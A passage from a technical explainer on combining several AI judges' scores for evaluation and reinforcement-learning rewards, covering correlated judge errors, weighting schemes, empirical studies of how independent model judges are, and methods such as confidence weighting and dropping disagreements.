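These judges vote independently within each kind of pair, but their errors have a correlation of 0.38 across all the pairs because they tend to be wrong on the same ones.

The beta-binomial model turns this idea into a general formula. It treats the chance that a judge is right as a quantity $q$ that varies from one comparison to the next, with

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

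The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of $q$ is $p$, and $\rho$ sets how much $q$ varies between comparisons. At $\rho = 0$, $q$ is the same for every comparison and Condorcet's formula applies. As $\rho$ approaches 1, nearly every comparison has a $q$ close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the judges are right together or wrong together. The table compares the model with independent voting and with the example above, all for judges who are right 70% of the time on average.

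| Judges | Independent | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.39 | Ordinary and misleading pairs, ρ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 73.1% | 71.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74.8% | 66.7% |

At $\rho = 0.95$, five votes in the beta-binomial model are still right only 70.0% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested the model by polling one judge several times and taking the majority vote. The independence formula missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one set of comparisons and 9.3 on another, while the beta-binomial formula missed by 0.8 and 0.4. The researchers estimated $\rho$ from the same votes, which makes a close match easier to get than it would be on new ones. With their smallest judge, accuracy was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. If the votes had been independent, accuracy would have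 fallen to 43% with five.

The last two columns of the table have almost the same average accuracy and the same correlation, yet one keeps rising and the other turns down. This can happen because, as Kaniovski (2008) explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, the jurors' accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how often the majority is right. It also depends on how often three or more jurors go wrong together. Kaniovski shows that under one assumption about those larger groups, enlarging a positively correlated jury can make the majority less accurate at first and more accurate later, while under another, correlation can make no difference.

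Krishna Ladha's work from the early 1990s, which Kaniovski reviews, gives conditions under which a majority vote among correlated jurors still does better than a single juror. The average correlation has to stay below a limit, which gets stricter as the jury grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large enough crowd can find the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the crowd grows. A panel whose correlation stays at 0.39 as judges are added does not meet that condition.

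The effective number of judges is only a rough guide for votes, because differences in difficulty can make judges' errors correlate without any shared mistake. Kohli calculates this number from the correlation of right-or-wrong errors, and by that formula nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 independent judges. But if nobody gets the easier half of comparisons wrong, and each judge has an independent 40% chance of error on the other half, the errors have a correlation of 0.25 across all comparisons. The formula would then cap the effective number at four, even though a large enough panel would get every comparison right. Kohli found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall, so this is more a limitation of the formula than a problem with those results.

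### Mean, median, majority or minimum

Here are the scores that judges P, Q and R gave four of the essays, combined in three ways.

| Essay | P, Q, R | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 9, 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 5, 8, 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the mean is the most precise of these rules. The median of five such scores has about 43% more variance than their mean, but one absurd score can't move it far. If four judges give an essay a 6 and the fifth gives it a 0 because its reply broke off early, the mean drops to 4.8 and the median stays at 6. A developer who expects such failures may reasonably choose the median despite its lower precision. Neither rule helps if most of the judges make the same error.

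A majority vote is the median of yes-or-no answers, so it resists one bad judge as the median does. It also discards how strongly each judge felt. If one judge scores A three points above F and two judges score F half a point above A, the majority favours F and the mean favours A. The majority is the better choice if the three-point gap is probably a mistake, and the mean is better if that judge noticed something the others missed.

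Unlike the mean, the minimum rewards agreement. A and F have the same mean, but F has the higher minimum because its judges disagree less. Random noise alone puts the expected minimum of four independent judges about one noise standard deviation below the true score. If the noise is equal for every essay, subtracting the group mean removes that offset. If judges vary more on unusual essays, the minimum discourages the policy from writing them, even when their average scores are just as high. The minimum is also a poor way to reduce noise, since with four judges it has about twice the variance of the mean. It makes sense where any one judge's objection should count heavily, for example when each judge checks for a different serious fault.

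Even a plain mean may give some judges more influence than others. Across the eight essays, R's scores have a variance of 8, compared with 4 for P and 4 for Q, so R has more influence than either on which essays score above the group mean. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same spread fixes this, but it also increases the influence of a judge whose scores vary little because that judge can't tell the essays apart.

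### Should better judges count for more?

If a developer knows how accurate each judge is, weights can help. Shapley and Grofman prove that for independent votes between two equally likely options, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability $p$ is proportional to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In one example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best judges gives an accuracy of 90.0%, an equal vote gives 87.7%, and a weighted vote gives 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two best judges decide when they agree, and the other three break ties when they don't. Weighting doesn't always improve on an equal vote, which is already optimal for three judges with accuracies of 65%, 60% and 70%. But if the 65% judge were right only 55% of the time, the best rule would be to follow the 70% judge alone.

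For scores, the standard method is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each judge in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of that judge's errors. This gives the most precise average when the errors are independent and no judge is biased. A plain mean of two such judges is less precise than the better judge alone if the other's variance is more than three times as large, so some weighting is worthwhile when judges are very unequal.

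But the variance has to include all of a judge's error, and the variance that a developer can easily measure is repeat noise. Take the two judges who each read essay D five times. Judge 1 was unbiased with a variance of 2, and judge 2 scored two points too high with a variance of 0.4. Inverse-variance weights based on repeat noise give judge 2 five times the weight of judge 1. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then 3.1, compared with 1.6 for the plain mean and 2 for judge 1 alone. Weights based on each judge's total squared error would bring it down to about 1.4, but calculating those takes the true score. (In GRPO, this matters only if the bias differs between essays.)

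In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate judges' accuracy without an answer key. They developed the method for errors in patient records, but it works for any judgement with a fixed set of categories. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority answers. It uses those answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, then uses the mistake rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

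A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, make independent errors, and are as likely to err on a good essay as on a bad one. If judges $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of essays, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three judges form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for the judges' three unknown accuracies. If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, for example, and each judge does better than chance, the judges must be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

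Now suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time and judges 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time, but judges 2 and 3 always give the same verdict because both overrate polished prose. Judge 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of essays, and they agree with each other on 100%. The same equations now estimate judge 1's accuracy at 66% and the other two's at 100%. Because the method counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy, it would give almost no weight to the best judge.

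The procedure also assumes that every question has one right answer. If six of ten readers live beside the main road and four drive to work, it would rate the four drivers as inaccurate judges of an essay about driving charges because they disagree with the majority. A developer who wants to know what readers prefer should not let the procedure give the drivers' verdicts less weight for that reason.

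Estimated weights have worked well where labellers differ greatly in skill. *Whose Vote Should Count More* jointly estimates each labeller's expertise and each image's difficulty, and its model outperformed majority voting on simulated and real data, even with careless or hostile labellers. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) also include item difficulty in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, because they found that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce important patterns in real ratings without it.

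Weighting the judges helps less on panels of leading AI models. The nine judges in Kohli's main experiment had error rates between 28% and 36%, so the log-odds formula gives the most accurate judge only about 1.6 times the weight of the least accurate. Kohli measured the gap between each panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of that gap, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Positive weights cannot correct an error that every judge makes.

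Estimating weights also adds an error of its own. If two judges are equally noisy and a developer measures each one's variance from ten readings, one will look more than three times as noisy as the other about one time in ten. Weighting them three to one on that evidence gives an average with 25% more variance than the plain mean, if their errors are independent. With equal variances and equal correlations, the variance for weights $w_j$ that add up to 1 is

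$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j w_j^2\right]$$

and equal weights make the sum as small as it can be. Kish later proposed a version of the design effect that allows for unequal weights in surveys, and Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, use the same assumptions to justify it.

A plain mean is safer than one with estimated weights when the judges have similar accuracy, when their errors probably overlap, or when the developer has few trusted answers to test them on. Weights are worth estimating when the judges' accuracy differs widely and the developer can measure it on many essays that trusted readers have scored.

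Judgements can be weighted unequally without estimating how accurate each one is. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose choices are correlated into blocs, deciding each bloc's verdict, and then combining the verdicts. Suppose a developer has three scores from one model and one from another. The errors in the first model's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the error in the second model's score is independent of them, and all four scores are equally noisy. The plain mean of the four scores has 61% of a single score's variance. Averaging the first model's three scores, and then averaging the result with the second model's score, reduces this to 49%.

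## How independent are the errors of real judges?

Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Researchers have measured this mostly on questions where they can check verdicts against a known answer or a large number of human labels. The results are discouraging for panels of AI models, though a panel can still be more accurate than a judge picked at random.

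### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 questions from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per question. The task in the MNLI and SNLI parts is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

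| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The last row comes from simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error rates as the real judges at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard).

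The real judges tended to be wrong on the same questions. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges guessing at random among the three labels would all be wrong on only about 26 questions in 1,000, and these judges were far more accurate than random guessing. All nine chose the same label on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent with the same average accuracy, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

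More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of this loss and sometimes added to it. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%, and weighting judges by the measured correlations between them lowered its accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

More judges didn't help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three tasks and got effective numbers of judges of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, all slightly lower than Kohli's figures for nine judges.

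### Hard questions and disputed labels

Shared difficulty accounts for some of this correlation. To measure how much, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. This keeps each judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but breaks every other link between the judges' errors. On MNLI, the shuffle reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty may matter more than this suggests, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for a language model. But nine judges who are only guessing will rarely all be wrong, so when all nine are wrong, something has usually misled them.

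Kohli also reports effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for simulated panels of ten people on the three tasks, about twice the models' figures. For each question, Kohli drew ten labels at random according to how the 100 annotators had answered, so the draws for any given question are independent. The remaining correlation works out at 0.08 to 0.16 and arises only because some questions divide people more than others. This may be a fair estimate for people picked at random from a large crowd, but colleagues with the same training could easily share more of their errors. The comparison also favours people because the majority's answer counts as right, so a mistake that most people make can't appear in it.

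The labels are a reason for caution, because some of the panel's shared errors are really interpretations that a minority of people hold. Of the 51 MNLI questions that the whole panel got wrong, 36 came from the third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Other shared errors look like a common habit. In about half of the confusions on these questions, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction, which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the questions.

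Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is also different from deciding whether an essay is good. RewardBench is closer to quality judgement because judges choose the better of two responses, although it has fixed right answers. Kohli's nine judges had an error correlation of 0.44 on it and an effective number of 1.99. Li and colleagues tested a more subjective task, in which a different panel of 32 models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic. At least 50 people had labelled each comment. The effective number was 1.68, so the judges' errors were no more independent on this more subjective task.

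For such tasks, Li and colleagues also replaced the single right answer with the whole distribution of human labels. They asked how many randomly chosen people would match that distribution as closely as the panel does. Let $h_i$ be the shares of people who chose each label on question $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ the shares of judges. The equivalent number of people is

$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1 - \|h_i\|^2\right), \qquad E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\bar{p}_i - h_i\|^2$$

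$J$ is the expected squared error from asking one random person per question, and asking $m$ people divides it by $m$. If people split 60–40 on every question, $J$ is 0.48, so a panel with an error of 0.16 is as accurate as three people. The panel of 32 judges was as accurate as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI, 3.4 on AlphaNLI and 1.5 on toxicity. Adding similar models indefinitely would raise the first three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

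All of these correlations describe errors across different questions. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is between the errors that remain after subtracting the group mean. That correlation could be higher or lower than 0.39.

### Better than which single judge?

Kohli's comparison with the best judge understates the panel's value to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the panel scored 72.0%, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came third there, was the best on SNLI and RewardBench, so finding the best judge for a task takes labelled examples from that task. With those examples, a developer can choose a single judge that can beat the panel using a ninth of the calls, but without them,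 using the panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made panels popular, is consistent with this. It compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three question-answering datasets, it measured agreement with human verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

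| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best of the three small judges | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 and cost about a seventh as much. But its best member did nearly as well as the whole panel on two datasets and slightly better on the third, so most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from the small judges being better at this task. The judges had a reference answer to compare against, and GPT-4 seems to have relied too much on outside knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

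Verga and colleagues found a larger gain from pooling when they ranked chatbots on open-ended prompts. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. This is encouraging for evaluation, but a ranking averages over hundreds of prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a panel would score one essay.

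*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) has the most impressive result for combining weak judges. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and AI judges to pick one of a Llama model's 100 answers to each question.

| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain mean of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
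| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

A plain mean of ten reward models did worse than the top-ranked one alone. Weaver discards the weakest verifiers, turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes, and weights each vote by the verifier's estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree, and uses known answers to only 1% of the questions to estimate how common right answers are.

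Weighting helped far more in Weaver than it did for Kohli, probably because Weaver's verifiers differed in success rate by up to 37.5 percentage points, while Kohli's judges were similarly accurate. Weaver's method assumes that verifiers err independently of one another, given whether the answer is right. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attributed to shared biases on hard examples.

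Weaver's test questions cover maths, science and general knowledge, and all have checkable answers. Essays have no answer key we could use to tell whether judges agree because they all reward polish.

### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. The difficulty of a multiple-choice question explains why both models get it wrong, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where questions had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A plausible wrong option could lead even unrelated models to choose it, but a panel of those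 models would still share the error.

They then used regression to see which pairs agreed most. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to predicted agreement. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose from 60% to about 74%. Shared origins mattered more on the second leaderboard, where coming from the same company added 7 points and having the same base architecture added 8. So two strong models from rival companies can easily agree more often than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

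Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, from the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

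$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity also uses the probabilities that models give each option, so two models that narrowly favour different options count as similar. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

It is less clear what causes this trend. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to drive it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, a different network architecture, did not obviously make models more diverse. Overlapping training text is another plausible cause, since developers all draw on much the same internet, but none of these studies tested this by varying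 the training text.

Similarity between judge and policy is also a problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. If the essay-writing policy and its judges had similar training, the judges are likely to miss the policy's weaknesses.

Some published correlations between forecasters' errors are too high because the randomness of the outcome enters every forecaster's error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, with the error defined as the predicted probability minus the outcome. By this definition, if three forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads for every toss in a series, their errors are identical and have a correlation of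 1, even though none of them has made a mistake.

A noisy human score also makes judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from a human rating had an average correlation of about 0.65. If the human rating is as noisy as each model's, that correlation would be 0.5 even if the models were independent. Li and colleagues saw the effect directly when they compared their panel on MNLI with different numbers of human labels. On a measure of how varied the judges' errors are, the panel was worth 4.2 people when they used all 100 labels per question, but only 3.4 when they used five. A developer who wants to know whether essay judges share errors should therefore compare them with the average of many readers, because using a single reader will exaggerate the overlap.

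### Correcting for a shared cause

If judges share a taste for long essays, it may be possible to estimate that taste and subtract it. Suppose an essay has quality $q$ and a length bonus $L$, and judge 1 gives it $q + L$ while judge 2 gives it $q + 2L$. The mean of the two scores is $q + 1.5L$, but doubling judge 1's score and subtracting judge 2's gives $2(q + L) - (q + 2L) = q$. This works only because length affects the judges unequally. If both added the same bonus, no combination of their scores could separate it from quality. The subtraction also amplifies random noise. If the noise in each score is independent and has equal variance, the corrected score has ten times the noise variance of the mean.

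*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from the biases judges share, without knowing the true quality or the causes of bias in advance. It uses how judges' scores vary together across many outputs to distinguish links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges at once. It then treats the strongest common factor as quality and the others as confounders. In scores of academic peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with the review's length.

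CARE did well on tasks that are closer to essay marking than ChaosNLI is. With 11 to 20 small judges, it came closer to human scores than a plain mean or a majority vote on all six scoring datasets, which included summaries and chatbot answers. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was 26.8%, though on that dataset it improved on a plain mean by only 9%. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. However, the wrong version can do worse than a plain mean. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time, a plain mean 63.4% and the other version 54.3%.

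The method relies heavily on the assumption that the strongest common factor is quality. If several judges respond more to polish than to substance, the method could keep polish and discard substance as a confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human-rated examples to check which factor represents quality, and this seems essential for essays.

### Changing the call, the prompt or the model

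Calling the same model again helps the least. Yang and colleagues polled judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The correlation between one judge's repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for correlated votes, five Qwen3 votes are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes, and five MiniMax votes to about 1.3. This is why four extra votes barely changed the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge.

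Rewording the request did little more in Kohli's tests. New wording, a different order of labels and a higher temperature each left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for written reasoning lowered both the effective number, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy. Kohli made each change to all nine judges at once, so these tests don't rule out a benefit from giving different judges different prompts. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that by reordering the answer options for one judge at a time. In 37 of 91 cases, the judge's errors became more similar to the rest of the panel's. In most of the others, the similarity fell less than it would have with random changes of the same size.

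Using models from different companies helps more than repeating one model, but company is a poor predictor of how independent two models' errors are. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for sets of seven drawn from the nine judges. Yang and colleagues' juries of different models also fell short of what independent votes would have achieved.

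Choosing judges by the measured overlap in their errors works better. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, and the best five of Kohli's nine judges had an effective number of 2.17, almost the same as all nine. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. Yet the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were 25% to 56% more varied. Li's team chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may be luck. The result would be useful even if accuracy only stayed level, since the obvious way to build a panel is to take the top models from a leaderboard.

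### Giving judges different evidence

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied false consensus, where every judge on a panel accepts a false claim. If three judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, independent errors would produce false consensus at a rate of $p_1p_2p_3$. The "lift" is the observed rate divided by this product. Three small models from different developers judged true claims that had been made false by changing a detail, such as a number or a name. On claims that a stronger model could recognise as false, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, a lift of 3.1, and 3.1% of those with a changed name, a lift of 18.1. The lift is hard to interpret without the observed rate, because it can be high even when false consensus is very rare. A third kind of change had a lift of 55, based on a single claim out of 296.

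A developer who calls in a better judge only when the cheap ones disagree will miss the errors they all share. Using larger models didn't remove these errors. Of 190 false scientific claims, the three small judges were unanimously wrong on 10, and a panel of much larger models was unanimously wrong on 21.

When the same three small judges had a trusted source to read alongside each claim, they had no false consensus on the changed numbers, the changed names or the scientific claims. Their errors on the scientific claims still had a correlation of 0.25 when they read a short extract and 0.11 when they read the full abstract, so the judges weren't independent, but they were accurate enough that all three were never wrong about the same claim. Zhou and Lin also found that sources made the panel worse at rejecting claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted 42 of 300 with a source and only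 about 4 without one, perhaps because checking the source distracted the judges from the claim's own logic.

Simple programs can also supply evidence that language models don't. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 programs that score properties such as structure and readability. They used human-labelled examples to choose which programs to add to the AI judges, and the error on a set of answers to questions was lowest after they had added eight. Such programs are crude and often biased, but they can be useful if their biases differ from those of the AI judges.

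In these studies, repeating calls and changing the wording made the judges' errors almost no more independent, and using a different company's model helped somewhat. Selecting models by their measured errors helped more, and trusted sources did the most to prevent unanimous mistakes. For the essays on driving charges, a judge given the city's traffic figures would probably add more than a fourth model given only the essay. But traffic figures can't show whether the prose is clear or the argument persuasive. For those questions, a developer needs judges whose tastes really differ, and has to compare them with a good number of human readers to find out whether they do.

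## Does training on several judges' scores give a better model?

Training on several judges' scores may give a better model, but the evidence is limited. In the few direct tests, leaving out the outputs on which judges disagree has helped more than averaging their scores. Most of the results come from a single training run per setting.

Anthropic gave an early report of a benefit in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its researchers trained a chatbot to be harmless using an AI model's verdicts on pairs of responses. Each verdict followed one of 16 principles, drawn at random, so averaging across principles happened only when the researchers fitted a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) to 182,831 of these verdicts. If half the principles favour one kind of response and half favour the other, the preference model learns to rate the two about equally.

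The paper calls this preference model "notably more robust" than one trained with a single principle throughout, but gives no figures. It does test the effect of using more principles at a different step, where the chatbot rewrote its own responses to satisfy a principle, and finds no significant difference in how harmless the rewrites were.

Combining principles can also change what the reward measures. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge that applied a list of principles with a majority vote over the same principles. The two picked the same response only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

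### Two judges instead of one

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested panels of judges in GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without any instruction training, on medical and scientific questions, using the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge read the whole rubric and gave each output one overall rating. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and 6,400 rollouts in total.

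The medical policies were tested on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against the benchmark's criteria. HealthBench scores run from 0 to 1, and a "point" below means 0.01.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
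| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Changing the judge moved the score by 4.3 points, slightly more than the gain from training with the weakest judge. Training on the plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores gave a result between those from training on each judge alone, but one point below their midpoint of 0.317. Picking one of the two judges at random would therefore have given a slightly better policy on average. This is disappointing, given that Kohli's panels were more accurate than their average member, but it is only one run.

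Picking a single judge by its reputation may not work either. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained policies with rewards from different judges on *AndroidWorld*, a set of phone tasks that a program can check, apparently with one run per judge. On the harder tasks, the best success rate was 30.2% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 27.9% with the larger GPT-5.2, while rule-based rewards gave 36.8%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which varied how a single judge scored, also found that more accurate judgements don't always make better training rewards.

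In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a small judge built on Qwen3-1.7B produced a better policy than training with a Qwen3-8B judge (0.643 against 0.594) and took about a tenth of the judging time. However, the small judge was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the final policies.

### Confidence weighting and dropping disagreements

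The best result in *Judging the Judges* came from a method called RaRE, which combines two ideas. The first is to give more weight to a judge that is more certain. Each judge rates an output from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability $p_j(k)$ that judge $j$ gives to each rating $k$. From these it calculates the judge's expected rating $E_j$, the variance $V_j$ of its probability distribution, and a confidence $c_j$:

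$$E_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_j(k), \qquad V_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k - E_j)^2\,p_j(k), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + V_j}$$

The reward is the confidence-weighted average, divided by 5 to bring it to at most 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose two judges rate essay D. The first puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5, so its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence 0.92. The second puts 50% on a 2 and 50% on a 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance 1 and its confidence 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is 3.71, compared with a plain mean of 3.55, and the reward is 0.74.

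The second idea is to ignore outputs on which the judges disagree too much. The method measures disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest rating, divided by the length of the scale:

$$d = \frac{\max_j E_j - \min_j E_j}{4}$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.30, the output gets the average reward of the remaining outputs in its group, so its advantage is zero and it has no direct effect on the update. For essay D, $d$ is $1.1/4$, or 0.275, which is just below the threshold, so the essay stays in. If the second judge had been certain of a 2, $d$ would have been 0.525 and D would have dropped out.

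Confidence helps only if confident judgements are more likely to be accurate. In one medical-ethics example, the rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, but the policy's answer defended overriding it. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer an expected rating of 4.99, so it was almost certain, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Dropping the answer from training stops the policy from learning it, but a reward from DeepSeek alone would have taught the policy to avoid it.

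Applying the dropping rule to judges Q and R from the earlier example shows another weakness. They scored the eight essays from 0 to 9, so a threshold of 0.30 drops any essay on which their scores differ by more than 2.7 points.

| Essay | Q | R | Gap | Mean | Mean minus average of kept essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 | dropped |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1.75 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +2.25 |
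| D | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | dropped |
| E | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | dropped |
| F | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 | +1.25 |
| G | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | dropped |
| H | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1.75 |

Dropping D is reasonable, because Q rates it above average and R rates it below. But A, E and G exceed the threshold only because Q generally gives higher scores than R. Both judges rate A above average and E and G below, yet the policy learns nothing from these three responses, including that it should avoid E, which has the lowest mean score. The rule also keeps B, although Q scores it three points below Q's average and R scores it one point above R's. Subtracting each judge's own average before measuring the gap would drop B, D and F instead.

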